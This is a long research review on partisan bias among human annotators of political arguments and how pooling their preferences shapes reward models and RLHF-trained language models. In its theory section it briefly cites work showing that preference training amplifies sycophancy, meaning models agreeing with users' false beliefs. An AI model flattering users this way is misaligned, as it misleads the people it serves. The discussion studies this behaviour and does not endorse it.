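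For the second study, the researchers rewrote the arguments in more conversational language and first gave participants a short logic lesson, which included four easy examples with immediate feedback. In one test argument, a judge believes that people may end the life of any living thing that is not a person. The judge also believes that a foetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end a foetus's life. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise covers only things that are not persons, but a reader who opposes abortion may easily accept it.

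After the lesson, the 1,489 participants answered correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the political bias remained. The study doesn't show whether the lesson reduced the bias, because every participant took it and the test differed from the one in the first study.

The third study found a weaker form of the same bias in a nationally representative sample of 552 liberals and 557 conservatives. The researchers left out people at the midpoint of the ideology scale to save money, so even this result comes from a more divided group than the public as a whole.

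Liberals and conservatives appeared about equally biased in the first two studies. The more conservative participants were, the higher they rated conservative conclusions and the lower they rated liberal ones, and the two effects were similar in size. In the third study, more conservative participants again rated conservative conclusions higher, but ideology had no detectable effect on ratings of liberal conclusions. Someone who read only the third study might attribute most of the bias to conservatives.

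Gampa and colleagues warn against that reading, because the arguments were not equally divisive. In the third study, agreement with the liberal and conservative conclusions differed by an average of 0.39 points among liberals and 1.48 points among conservatives, so conservatives had far more reason to treat the two sets of arguments differently. On a separate set of non-political syllogisms, the two groups performed about equally well. The studies show bias on both left and right, but do not establish which is larger.

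### Separating party from belief

The evidence so far mostly concerns what people believe. Party could matter separately from belief if a Democrat trusts a reason less because it sounds Republican or because a Republican gave it. This is difficult to test in the United States because party and political values are so closely correlated. A Democrat who gives a low rating to an argument against gun control usually both disagrees with its conclusion and associates it with Republicans, and either could lower the rating.

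One solution is to compare people who agree on an issue but belong to different parties. *The partisan penalty* did this in three of four studies, which had 4,406 participants in total. Participants rated reasons for or against statements they had endorsed or rejected. They gave lower ratings to reasons from people in the other party, even when those people shared their stance. Independents who lean towards a party did the same.

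In preference data, two arguments with the same conclusion may still divide annotators by party. A Democrat and a Republican might both support a waiting period for gun purchases, one because it reduces suicides and the other because it gives the police time to check for criminals. The simple calculation assigns one bonus per conclusion, so the congeniality effect cancels in a same-side pair. If each annotator finds the other's reason weaker, it doesn't cancel completely. Annotators may discount the other party's reasons because they hold different values and find different reasons relevant, not necessarily because they are hostile to that party.

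The fourth study removed that ambiguity by keeping the reason the same and changing its party label. Ratings reversed when the researchers swapped the labels, which neither the wording of the reason nor the participant's position on the issue can explain. Exploratory analyses suggest that the discount is smaller among people with warmer feelings towards the other party and larger when disagreement makes people angry.

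Party labels don't affect every political judgement. In *A political spectrograph*, only some participants saw the speaker's supposed party, and seeing it made little difference to where they placed the speaker's statement on an ideological scale. But the labels always matched the group of statements, so participants may have learned little from them that they couldn't guess. Participants also didn't judge how good the statements were.

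Another approach is to measure belief and party in the same people and estimate the effect of each. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three preregistered studies of this kind with 3,000 participants. The researchers independently varied whether an argument about climate change was logical and which side it supported. When arguments appeared in a neutral context, prior beliefs influenced judgements far more than party or logic did.

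An estimate of party's effect with belief held constant can understate how much the two parties' supporters differ in their ratings, because it compares Democrats and Republicans who think the same about climate change. In an ordinary panel their beliefs differ, and that difference contributes to the partisan divergence in the labels. If party also shapes those beliefs, holding them constant removes some of party's influence.

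The estimate can also err in the other direction. Suppose a researcher records only whether people think humans are warming the planet. Two people who give the same answer may disagree about how serious the warming is or what governments should do. If Democrats and Republicans differ on those points, the estimated effect of party will include the effect of these unmeasured beliefs.

In the climate studies, participants who saw arguments in a hostile partisan context relied less on their prior beliefs and gave lower ratings to arguments they would normally favour. The hostile context didn't increase partisan bias or make people reason less well. These results seem to conflict with the label experiment, perhaps because people dislike attacks even from their own side, while a bare party label gives them a reason to trust or distrust the speaker. The climate studies also covered only one topic,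 on which many people will already have heard the main arguments.

Countries with several parties make it easier to separate the effect of party from that of values, since people with similar values may support different parties. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked Germans to judge factual claims about climate, energy, crime and migration. They measured bias as the difference in a person's accuracy between claims whose correct answer suits the left and claims whose correct answer suits the right. In their main study of 1,359 people, bias appeared to reflect both group identity and political values. Judging whether a claim is true differs from judging whether an argument is good, but the result supports treating party and belief as separate influences.

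### Writing for one's own side and for the other

In *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023) asked 597 ordinary Democrats and Republicans to choose a topic and write an argument to persuade a member of their own party, a member of the other party or an average American. Writers in the top quarter for persuasiveness earned double pay. Another 3,131 people each rated six arguments on how strong, valid and satisfying they were.

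Arguments written for the writer's own party scored 0.21 standardised units higher than those written for an average American, and arguments written for the other party scored 0.38 lower. The pattern did not differ detectably between Democratic and Republican judges.

The total gap of 0.59 units combines two effects. Judges probably rated their own side higher, particularly since they could see each writer's party. The writers also knew which party they were addressing, and someone who misunderstands the other party will choose poor arguments for that audience. Lees and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show each argument to judges from both parties, regardless of its intended audience.

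Judges also rated arguments by liberals as somewhat more persuasive than arguments by conservatives. The judges knew each writer's party, so prejudice against conservatives could explain some of the difference. Lees and colleagues found little sign that the difference came only from Democratic judges.

The judges' high agreement on the ranking of the arguments, 0.83, describes averages over many judges. Each argument received ratings from about 31 people, and by the Spearman–Brown formula an average over that many can reach 0.83 when individuals agree at only about 0.14. The figure also does not show that the parties agree with each other, because most arguments went only to judges from the party the writer was addressing.

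### The Bayesian defence of using prior beliefs

In 2007, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that people should let their beliefs affect how strong an argument seems. In their model, as Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues summarise it, argument quality, argument type and prior belief should all have sizeable effects on perceived quality. An annotator who takes her beliefs into account may therefore be reasoning well.

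The model applies Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a Democrat is 80% confident that a waiting period would save lives and a Republican is 20% confident. They read the same argument and agree that its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The Democrat's odds rise from 4 to 12, which is 92% confidence, and the Republican's rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is 43%.

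Whether the Democrat and the Republican should rate the argument differently depends on what the rating means. If it means "How convinced are you now?", the Democrat should give a much higher rating. If it means "How much did this change your mind?", the Republican should give the higher rating, because his confidence rose by 23 percentage points and hers by 12. If it means "How well does the evidence support the conclusion?", both should give the same rating, because the likelihood ratio is 3 for both. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and belief still raised the ratings.

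A defender of the model can reply that people with different background beliefs may also rationally disagree about the likelihood ratio. One of the good arguments in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments compares the high US gun homicide rate with the rate in other rich countries. Readers will find this strong evidence for stricter gun laws if they think such laws explain the difference, but not if they attribute it to poverty or gangs.

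The inconsistent arguments test this reply, though less decisively than they might appear to. If Democrats and Republicans gave every sentence the same weight, they would agree on which conclusion the sentences supported more and prefer the same version. They preferred opposite versions, which rules out Bayesian readers who share likelihood ratios and rate only how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

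The result could still arise if readers assign different likelihood ratios to the same sentences. Suppose a Democrat gives the sentence about bodily autonomy a ratio of 4 in favour of legal abortion and the sentence about disposable life a ratio of 1/2. Multiplied together, these give 2, so the text supports legal abortion. A Republican who gives the same sentences ratios of 2 and 1/4 gets 1/2, so for him the text supports a ban. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and each correctly prefers the version that agrees with their own view. The experiment therefore shows that belief affects the rating, but not that the effect is irrational.

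The syllogism results are harder to explain as rational updating. Participants had to take the premises as true, and validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is plausible, so neither prior confidence nor doubts about the premises should have affected their answers. Someone who can't work out the logic might still guess that an argument with a believable conclusion is sound. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues think something like this happens when arguments are hard to follow, and people instead answer the easier question of whether they believe the conclusion. In their view, the effect of belief on ratings is probably a mixture of rational updating and this kind of substitution.

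Swapping the party label changes neither the reason nor the participant's prior belief in the conclusion, so a Bayesian explanation must also assume that the speaker's party is evidence of the speaker's reliability. A Republican who thinks other Republicans are better informed can reasonably give more weight to facts they report that he can't check himself. This explanation works better for reasons that depend on the speaker's word than for reasons the reader can assess from the text alone. *The partisan penalty* links the discount to anger and coldness towards the other party, which fits dislike of the source better than a calm estimate of reliability, although people may also dislike sources they have found unreliable.

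The 2024 experiment provides a small test of source effects because its authority-based arguments quoted politicians, celebrities and organisations. The one for legal abortion relied on Joe Biden, the president at the time. If people judged such figures mainly by their politics, belief should have affected ratings of authority-based arguments more than ratings of the others. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues found no sign of this. However, each participant saw only two authority-based arguments, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

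Evidence on how people think while they judge arguments doesn't clearly favour motivated reasoning either. *Reasoning about climate change* compared quick, intuitive judgements with ones made after deliberation, and found nothing that uniquely supported the idea that people deliberate to defend their side. Judgements of arguments against action on climate change fitted an account in which people check new information against what they already believe. Deliberation had no significant effect on judgements of arguments for action, a result none of the competing accounts had predicted.

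Even if the Bayesian defence were entirely correct, preference data would still contain disagreement, because two rational annotators with different beliefs can give opposite labels to the same pair. The defence does affect how to interpret a Republican's low rating of an argument for gun control. The rating contains much more information about the argument if he doubts its facts than if he guessed its quality from its conclusion or reacted to its source.

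### What these experiments can't show about trained annotators

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or members of paid survey panels. In the two smaller Deans-Browne experiments, each participant rated eight arguments once and received no feedback. A professional annotator may judge hundreds of responses, follow detailed guidelines and hear from a supervisor when her labels look odd. Practice might teach her to set her opinions aside, but it might also make her faster and more reliant on first impressions. No experiment described here followed annotators over time.

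Research on scientists suggests that expertise may help. *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* (Jarrett, 2016) describes research in which advanced doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers assessed arguments more by their internal consistency and quality than by their own knowledge or opinions. However, years of scientific training are very different from a few hours of annotation training, and a scientist who is careful with a research argument may be less careful with one about abortion.

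Other evidence suggests that general education or a brief course won't be enough to remove political bias. Gampa and colleagues still found it after a lesson in logic. Stolp and colleagues found that ideological bias was distinct from formal education and political knowledge, so a developer can't assume that better-educated or better-informed annotators will be less partisan.

The texts also differ from those that annotators usually see. A 75-word argument for one side, written by a person, has little room for qualifications, while a language model may produce several paragraphs, mention objections or decline to take a side. Longer answers give annotators more to assess besides the conclusion, such as factual errors and relevance to the prompt, which could weaken the effect of belief. But they also contain more claims that an annotator's politics might lead her to doubt.

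Party labels are less of a concern for ordinary preference data, since a model's answer usually doesn't have one. *The partisan penalty* is more relevant for its first three studies, in which participants gave lower ratings to the other party's reasons, because a model can give a reason typical of one party without naming the party. An annotator who believes that a chatbot or its maker leans left might still see the chatbot as a partisan source, but these experiments didn't test that.

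The biggest difference from collecting preference data is that participants in the main rating experiments scored arguments one at a time instead of choosing between two. If we assume, for simplicity, that one rating point equals one point of Bradley–Terry score, the 2025 figures imply that someone with the strongest beliefs would choose an inconsistent argument for their own side over a good one for the other side about 63% of the time. Seeing the two arguments together could lower that figure by making the inconsistency easier to notice, or raise it by making the choice feel like a vote.

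## What labelled datasets show about annotators' politics

A few of the researchers who build datasets of labelled text have recorded their annotators' politics. These datasets resemble training data more than the experiments do, because annotators label many texts for pay and the labels are often used to train or test software. But they are less controlled, since few of these researchers balanced their texts for side and quality. Like the experiments, the datasets mainly show how people judge text, which is the step before a chatbot learns from those judgements.

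### Editorials, generated arguments and debate votes

*Challenge or Empower* (El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the few datasets on argument quality that groups annotators by their politics. The researchers hired 24 American freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree and used a quiz from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, to sort them into 12 liberals and 12 conservatives. Three liberals and three conservatives read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials from 2005 to 2007, without seeing the title or the newspaper's name. Each reader then said whether the editorial had challenged their stance on the issue, reinforced it or had no effect.

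El Baff and colleagues judge an editorial by its effect on both liberals and conservatives. They count it as high quality if it challenges both sides, or challenges one and reinforces the other. An editorial about police officers who killed Sean Bell, an unarmed man, qualifies because it challenged conservatives and reinforced liberals. A developer who took a majority vote of all six annotators would lose the opposing labels that this judgment depends on.

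Liberals said that an editorial reinforced their stance in 65% of their judgements, and conservatives said so in 46%. Conservatives more often reported no effect (43%, against 24% for liberals). Both sides felt challenged about equally often, in 11% or 12% of judgements. On 338 of the 1,000 editorials, though, a majority of each side felt reinforced.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 among liberals, 0.29 among conservatives and 0.16 for everyone together. El Baff and colleagues got almost the same values (0.30, 0.32 and 0.17) when they calculated alpha for whether an editorial had any effect at all, regardless of direction. Most of the drop across the combined group is therefore probably not due to liberals and conservatives who both find an editorial powerful but answer "reinforced" and "challenged", which the first calculation counts as disagreement.

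These alphas are hard to reconcile with the percentages published beside them. In 48% of cases, all three liberals agreed on whether an editorial had an effect. Given how often liberals answered "no effect", all three would agree by chance about 46% of the time, which implies an alpha of about 0.04 instead of the published 0.30. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for conservatives instead of 0.32. The difference in how often the two sides felt reinforced doesn't depend on alpha, so it is more reliable.

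Even that gap is hard to interpret, because all the editorials came from one left-leaning newspaper. The conservative annotators may have found fewer of them reinforcing because they disagreed with more of them, or because they seldom find any editorial reinforcing. Editorials from a conservative newspaper would help to separate these explanations, because the gap should reverse if disagreement caused it. Without them, nobody can calculate the interaction between an annotator's politics and an argument's side.

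In *The Moral Debater* (2022), Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues had three strong liberals and three strong conservatives rank three versions of each argument by how effective they found them. The researchers generated the arguments, for and against ten topics such as globalisation, with IBM's Project Debater, an automated debating system. One version appealed to care and fairness, which moral psychologists associate with liberals, and another to loyalty, authority and purity, which they associate more with conservatives. The researchers did not control the morals in the third version.

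Agreement on the rankings, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.29 for all six people, 0.35 among the three liberals and 0.51 among the three conservatives. W tends to be higher for smaller groups. If everyone ranks at random, it averages 1/m for m people, or 0.17 for six and 0.33 for three. The higher values within each side are therefore not enough to show that people agreed more with their own side, and the liberals' 0.35 is barely better than chance.

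A standard formula converts W into the average correlation between two people's rankings:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The average correlation between annotators was 0.15 across all six people, 0.03 among the liberals and 0.27 among the conservatives. The correlation between a liberal and a conservative must therefore also have averaged about 0.15, which means the liberals in this study agreed more with the conservatives than with one another.

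Each ranking compared three arguments for the same position, so we shouldn't expect a large partisan split from people's tendency to favour arguments they agree with. The study tests whether liberals and conservatives prefer different kinds of reasons, and the six annotators' preferences were mostly similar. Both groups ranked the care-and-fairness version first more often than either alternative, liberals 40% of the time and conservatives 50%.

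Debate websites supply far more judges. Alshomary and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie, *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, among work showing that facts about an audience, such as its religious and political background, help to predict which arguments persuade it. Unlike paid annotators, visitors to these sites choose which debates to read and vote on, and some may vote to support a side without weighing the arguments. A vote for the debater they agree with could therefore come from a biased judgement of the arguments or from not judging them at all.

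### The wording of guidelines

Annotators can also disagree about whether a text contains an argument. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested whether political differences in this judgement depend on the instructions. They recruited 1,013 Americans, balanced between liberals and conservatives and between men and women, to label 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. Each person labelled about ten sentences under one of four guidelines adapted from earlier projects.

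| What a sentence needs in order to count | Difference between liberals' and conservatives' labels |
|---|---|
| An opinionated claim | Not significant |
| A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.01 |
| Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | p ≤ 0.0001 |
| Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.001 |

Under the last three guidelines, conservatives accepted more sentences than liberals did. Conservative men accepted the most and stood apart from every other group. Conservative women's labels were closer to liberal men's than to conservative men's, so comparing all liberals with all conservatives hides much of the pattern.

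In this experiment the loosest definition produced the smallest gap, although a developer might expect stricter instructions to leave less room for politics. People may find it easier to agree that a sentence states an opinion than that it offers evidence, particularly if they already disagree about the facts. But the guidelines also differed in their examples and phrasing, so we can't tell which part of the wording mattered.

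The p-values for these differences are probably too low, because the tests treated each person's ten or so labels as independent. Under the loosest guideline, liberals and conservatives accepted similar numbers of sentences, but agreement between the groups on which sentences to accept was low. Each combination of politics and gender supplied only one label per sentence under each guideline, so group differences are hard to separate from ordinary differences between individuals.

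Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared how many sentences each political group accepted. They did not report whether conservatives were more likely to accept arguments against a minimum wage and liberals more likely to accept arguments for one. Their result shows that instructions can change political differences in labelling, so far as the number of accepted sentences goes, but those differences may not come from annotators favouring arguments they agree with.

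Their data also suggest how annotators' politics can affect a dataset that doesn't record them. The 600 sentences came from an existing dataset, whose original labels matched the new liberal annotators' labels best under three of the four guidelines. The researchers then trained a classifier on about 17,000 other sentences from the same dataset and compared its output with each group's labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.02 to 0.04 lower for conservative men than for the group it matched best. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues infer that the original annotators were probably liberal and mostly female. The evidence doesn't establish this, because liberal women also agreed best with the other groups in general and might have matched almost any set of labels.

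### Saying what a text means

Two annotators might rate an argument differently because they understood it differently. Several datasets test this with questions about what a text says, and the answers mostly differ only slightly between political groups.

Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, ran the same experiment on 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements and said whether the speaker supported a policy, opposed it or took no stance. Some statements were clear, such as one that immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as one that many immigrants were crossing the border. Half saw the name of the party making the statement, and the others saw only "X".

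People ideologically far from a party identified its position about as accurately as people close to it. For vague statements, ideological distance had small and inconsistent effects. When the researchers counted only "no stance" as correct, Dutch participants far from the party scored about ten percentage points higher than those close to it. When they also accepted a reasonable guess at the party's position, Americans far from the party scored about five points lower than those close to it.

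Hiding the party's name didn't change the effect of ideological distance. In an exploratory analysis, it made people slightly less likely to read a position into a vague statement (80% did so, compared with 85% when they saw the name).

The global-warming dataset described earlier supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues collected eight judgements on each of 2,050 statements, and agreement between annotators (alpha) ranged from 0.54 to 0.64, well above most figures for argument quality. Republicans tended to see slightly more concern in the statements, but this difference was hardly larger than the one between women and men. Luo and colleagues had predicted its direction, because someone who doubts the threat may be quicker to notice when a writer stresses it. A congeniality effect on argument ratings would have a different source, since it concerns how good a statement seems rather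 than which side it takes.

COVID-19 vaccines are a harder test because the subject divides the parties sharply. Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, had a Democrat, a Republican and an Independent label each of 2,000 YouTube comments. In all, 201 annotators recorded whose experience a comment described, whether that person had received a vaccine, and whether the comment expressed regret about it.

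| Label | Kappa for all three annotators | Kappa between Democrats and Republicans | Party difference in how often annotators used each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose experience | 0.51 | 0.51 | p < 0.001 |
| Vaccinated or not | 0.43 | 0.44 | p = 0.43 |
| Regret or not | 0.45 | 0.42 | p = 0.21 |

Party had a detectable effect on only one label. It had no detectable effect on the label about regret, where one might most expect Democrats and Republicans to differ. Democrats and Republicans agreed about as well as the whole panel did. On regret, Republicans agreed less with Independents (0.37) than with Democrats, which is hard to explain as a conflict between the two parties.

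This is good evidence that politically charged text does not always divide annotators by party. It is weaker evidence about argument quality, because a Republican and a Democrat can agree that a comment expresses regret about a vaccine and still disagree about whether it gives a good reason to refuse one. Each comment also had only one annotator from each party, so nobody can compare agreement between the parties with agreement within them.

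In *What Sounds "Right" to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) asked 158 annotators for a judgement with more room for interpretation. The annotators read pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, organisation or ideology, one by a left-leaning user and one by a right-leaning user, and said which author was more likely to be on the left or the right. Agreement (alpha) was 0.39 overall and not much better among people with the same politics, with 0.43 on the left, 0.37 on the right and 0.33 in the centre. Still, the majority answers of left-leaning and right-leaning annotators differed more often than those of any other pair of groups.

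Some of those differences were related to annotators' politics. Annotators were reluctant to attribute abuse of the other side to someone who shared their politics. Right-leaning annotators, for example, were less likely than liberals to think that a post calling Joe Biden a paedophile came from the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that annotators wanted to avoid answers that would reflect badly on their own side, even though the task wasn't about them.

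### Judging offensive comments

Party also has a modest overall effect on ratings of offensive language, where people evaluate a text rather than report what it says. This suggests that the small effect of party is not limited to reporting tasks.

Pandita and colleagues compared agreement within political groups with agreement within random groups of the same size. On comments about American news videos, agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.18 among Democrats and 0.14 among Republicans, while random groups typically reached 0.16. Belonging to the same party was therefore a weak predictor of how well two people would agree. Agreement between Democrats and people outside their party was 0.148, compared with about 0.162 for random groups, a small but statistically significant difference.

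A small average difference between parties can hide strong disagreement on particular subjects, such as the abortion comments in the same collection. People of any party would recognise many of the other comments as insults, and these lower the average. The same could happen in a large set of preference pairs if only a few prompts ask for political arguments.

Members of a group didn't always agree that a comment targeting them was offensive, either. Pandita and colleagues describe a comment suggesting that Democrats would soon count abortions as COVID-19 deaths. All the Independents who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. The researchers chose such examples to illustrate their method, so we can't tell how common these cases are, but they show why a text's apparent target is a poor guide to how each party will rate it.

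### Which side agrees more with itself

Several of these researchers report that one political side is more united in its judgements than the other, but they don't agree on which. This matters to developers because a group whose members disagree more needs more annotators to produce a stable average.

| Dataset and judgement | People, left and right | Agreement on the left | Agreement on the right |
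|---|---|---|---|
| El Baff: how an editorial affected the reader | 12 and 12 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| El Baff: whether it had any effect | 12 and 12 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Alshomary: ranking generated arguments | 3 and 3 | 0.35 (W) | 0.51 (W) |
| Shen and Rosé: guessing an author's politics | 89 and 43 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Pandita: offensive news comments | 247 and 262 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Pandita: toxic comments | 352 and 232 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
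| Pandita: toxic comments after screening | 349 and 220 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

All figures are alphas except the two marked W. The left is Democrats in Pandita's data, and liberals or left-leaning people elsewhere.

The strongest claim for the right comes from the smallest study, which covered three conservatives and three liberals. Alshomary and colleagues remark that their result fits a common belief that conservatives are more unified, but one liberal with unusual taste would affect two of the three possible pairs of liberals. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the two sides in general.

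El Baff and colleagues found that liberal annotators agreed with one another slightly more than conservative annotators did, and suggest this is because the liberals in their sample held views further from the political centre. That explanation is about the particular people they hired. The conservatives agreed more, however, on whether an editorial had any effect, and the doubts about how the team calculated alpha apply to all four values.

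In most of the datasets with more people, the left is more united than the right, but the largest gap among them, in the toxicity data, depended on a few annotators. The screening described earlier turned Republicans from the least united group into the most united, although it removed only 12 Republicans, or 5% of those in the data. The screening favoured people who agreed with everyone else, so the rise in agreement doesn't prove that the 12 were careless, and they may have sincerely held unusual views. In the news comments data, Republicans were less united than Democrats after similar screening, at 0.17 against 0.24.

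The tasks also differ, which makes it even less likely that one party's annotators are more consistent overall. Guessing whether a Reddit user is left-wing depends partly on knowing how people talk on Reddit, and Shen and Rosé found lower agreement among annotators who didn't use the site or rarely followed political news. Finding a comment toxic depends more on personal tolerance for insults. A group could easily agree on one task but not the other. The evidence doesn't support assuming that either party's annotators are more consistent, so a developer would have to measure agreement on the actual task.

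### What dataset releases include

Other researchers can check a dataset for partisan divergence only if its creators release each annotator's labels and political views. Of the 103 argument-quality datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 24 included individual labels, and only two of those also included each annotator's political views.

One of the two is the editorial dataset. Stephanie Lukin and colleagues created the other in 2017 to study how personality affects persuasion. It records how arguments from social media changed the stances of a representative sample of 637 Americans, and has 100 items with 20 annotators each. If 28% of the sample identified with each party, as in Gallup's 2024 figures, a typical item would have five or six Democrats and as many Republicans. That is too few to estimate the partisan gap on one argument reliably, but enough for a useful average over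 the whole set.

Romberg and colleagues also ran a pilot study comparing ratings from experts, students and crowdworkers. It did not compare political groups. On 304 arguments from online debates, agreement on overall quality (alpha) was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among students and 0.14 among crowdworkers. It fell to 0.13 when they combined the experts and students.

They then calculated how well a hypothetical model that had perfectly learned the experts' average ratings would predict the students' averages. On a scale from 1 to 3, it would be wrong by an average of 0.69 points. All of this error would come from using the experts' judgements in place of the students', since the model predicts the experts' averages perfectly. The same problem would arise between parties if their average ratings differed, but the pilot gives no estimate of how large it would be.

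A difference between students and crowdworkers, like the one in the pilot, could be mistaken for a difference between parties if a developer recruited Democrats through a university and Republicans through a crowdwork website. To avoid this, the developer would need to recruit both groups from the same source and give them the same training.

Romberg and colleagues want dataset creators to publish more about their annotators, but warn that finer detail makes individuals easier to identify. The risk is greatest in small panels. In a dataset with 24 annotators, someone's political type and five personality scores could be enough for a colleague to recognise them.

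The review covers argument quality, so its 24 datasets with individual labels don't include large collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers, such as PRISM, Community Alignment and MultiPref. Its counts therefore don't show whether those collections record annotators' American party affiliation. Even if they do, a researcher would need enough pairs in which the two answers argue for opposite political conclusions.

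## What pooling a divided panel's preferences does in theory

A standard reward model does not account for annotators' politics, so when Democrats and Republicans disagree about which of two responses is better, it learns a single probability between the Democratic and Republican ones. The mathematics of training can be used to predict how that probability affects the reward and then the language model. The worked examples below use invented numbers, and most of the formal results are proofs about idealised training rather than measurements of real models.

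### A small lead on a mostly Democratic panel

Suppose an argument for stricter gun laws (left) and an argument against them (right) are equally good. Democrats prefer the left argument with probability 0.75 and Republicans with probability 0.25. If 65% of annotators are Democrats, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the left argument is:

0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model reproduces this figure by scoring the left argument about 0.30 higher than the right one, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.575 / 0.425). This lead matches neither party's preferences, since Democrats' choices alone imply a lead of 1.10 for the left argument and Republicans' imply the same lead for the right one.

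Annotators rarely judge any one pair often enough to reveal a lead of 0.30. The lead appears across thousands of different pairs, as training gives slightly higher scores to features the left-wing arguments share.

Majority voting enlarges the left argument's lead. If three annotators drawn at random from this panel vote on each pair, the left argument wins with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is 0.575. This is about 0.61, which raises the reward gap from 0.30 to 0.45. With five annotators the probability is 0.64, and with 101 it is about 0.94. A two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, so adding voters makes the minority's choices less visible. If the developer keeps all three choices as separate training examples, the probability stays at 0.575. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues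 (2025) found that this choice substantially changed how toxic their trained models were.

### How optimisation enlarges the lead

How far the language model follows this lead depends on the penalty for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient, β, sets how heavily the penalty counts. The best possible solution has an exact form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to study how training treats minority preferences:

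π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, r(y) is the reward, and π(y) is the probability after training. For two arguments, training multiplies the starting odds by exp(reward gap / β). With a gap of 0.30 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 20. A model that began at even odds would then write the left argument 95% of the time, although only 57.5% of annotators' choices favoured it. If the labels came from three-person majority votes, the odds would be about 94 to 1.

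At β = 1, the same model would write the left argument 57.5% of the time, matching the panel. Xiao and colleagues show that this match depends on the starting model giving all responses equal probability, which real language models don't do. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the panel's odds to the tenth power. With no penalty, even a 51% preference would make the model write the favoured response every time.

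The result also depends on how often the model wrote each argument before training. A model that initially wrote the left argument 2% of the time would write it about 30% of the time after the same training. If the model never wrote an argument before training, it won't write it afterward, however large the reward.

A real model can write many arguments for each side. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general rule, which they apply to models that agree with users' false beliefs. Training makes a feature more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r / β) among the starting model's own responses, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty is strong, the side with the higher average reward gains. When it is weak, a side with a lower average can still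 gain if a few of its arguments have very high rewards.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar rule for best-of-N selection, in which a system drafts N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In the gun example, a model that is equally likely to draft either argument, and that drafts four responses, would return the left argument unless all four drafts made the right argument, so the odds of returning the left argument would be 15 to 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.30.

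### Why real training may stop far short

The formula describes perfect optimisation of a reward learned from unlimited data. Developers often stop training before reaching that optimum, and Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has done so partly to limit this kind of distortion. A neural network also can't adjust the probability of each response separately, because making one argument more likely changes the probability of many others too.

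Zhang and colleagues' reward models were decisive on divided pairs, so in practice a reward model might turn a 57.5% preference into a reward gap larger than the calculated 0.30.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models to sign their answers with a first name and simulated 60 annotators in three groups, who favoured some names over others. All three groups tended to favour women's names, but on names associated with Black or white people, one group of 20 leaned the opposite way from the other 40. The average lean was about one point of Bradley–Terry score in both cases. The starting models used each kind of name about half the time, but after DPO they used the favoured kind 96% to 99% of the time. Opposition from a third of the annotators weakened the lean in the labels but did not prevent the shift.

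In a public dataset of chatbot preferences, real annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting almost equally, by 0.99 and 0.98 points. DPO made a small model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (pieces of words), but changed its use of Markdown too little to distinguish from random variation. The strength of a preference in the labels was therefore a poor guide to how much training would change the model. A political lean in the labels might change the model's answers clearly, as the preference for length did, or have little detectable effect, like the preference for Markdown.

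The direction of the change is easier to predict. Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for responses that endorsed a user's mistake with the rewards for responses that corrected it. Whichever type had the higher average reward became more common under best-of-N selection.

### When the weaker argument wins

Now suppose the right argument is better by 0.4 points, and that annotators in each party add 1.2 points to their own side's argument. Democrats favour the left argument by 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points and choose it 69% of the time. Republicans favour the right argument by 1.6 points and choose the left one 17% of the time. The pooled choices depend on the share of Democrats:

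| Democrats on the panel | Choices for the left argument | Left argument's reward lead | Model's odds at β = 0.1, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | −0.29 | 17 to 1 for the right |
| 60% | 48.1% | −0.08 | 2 to 1 for the right |
| 65% | 50.7% | +0.03 | 1.3 to 1 for the left |
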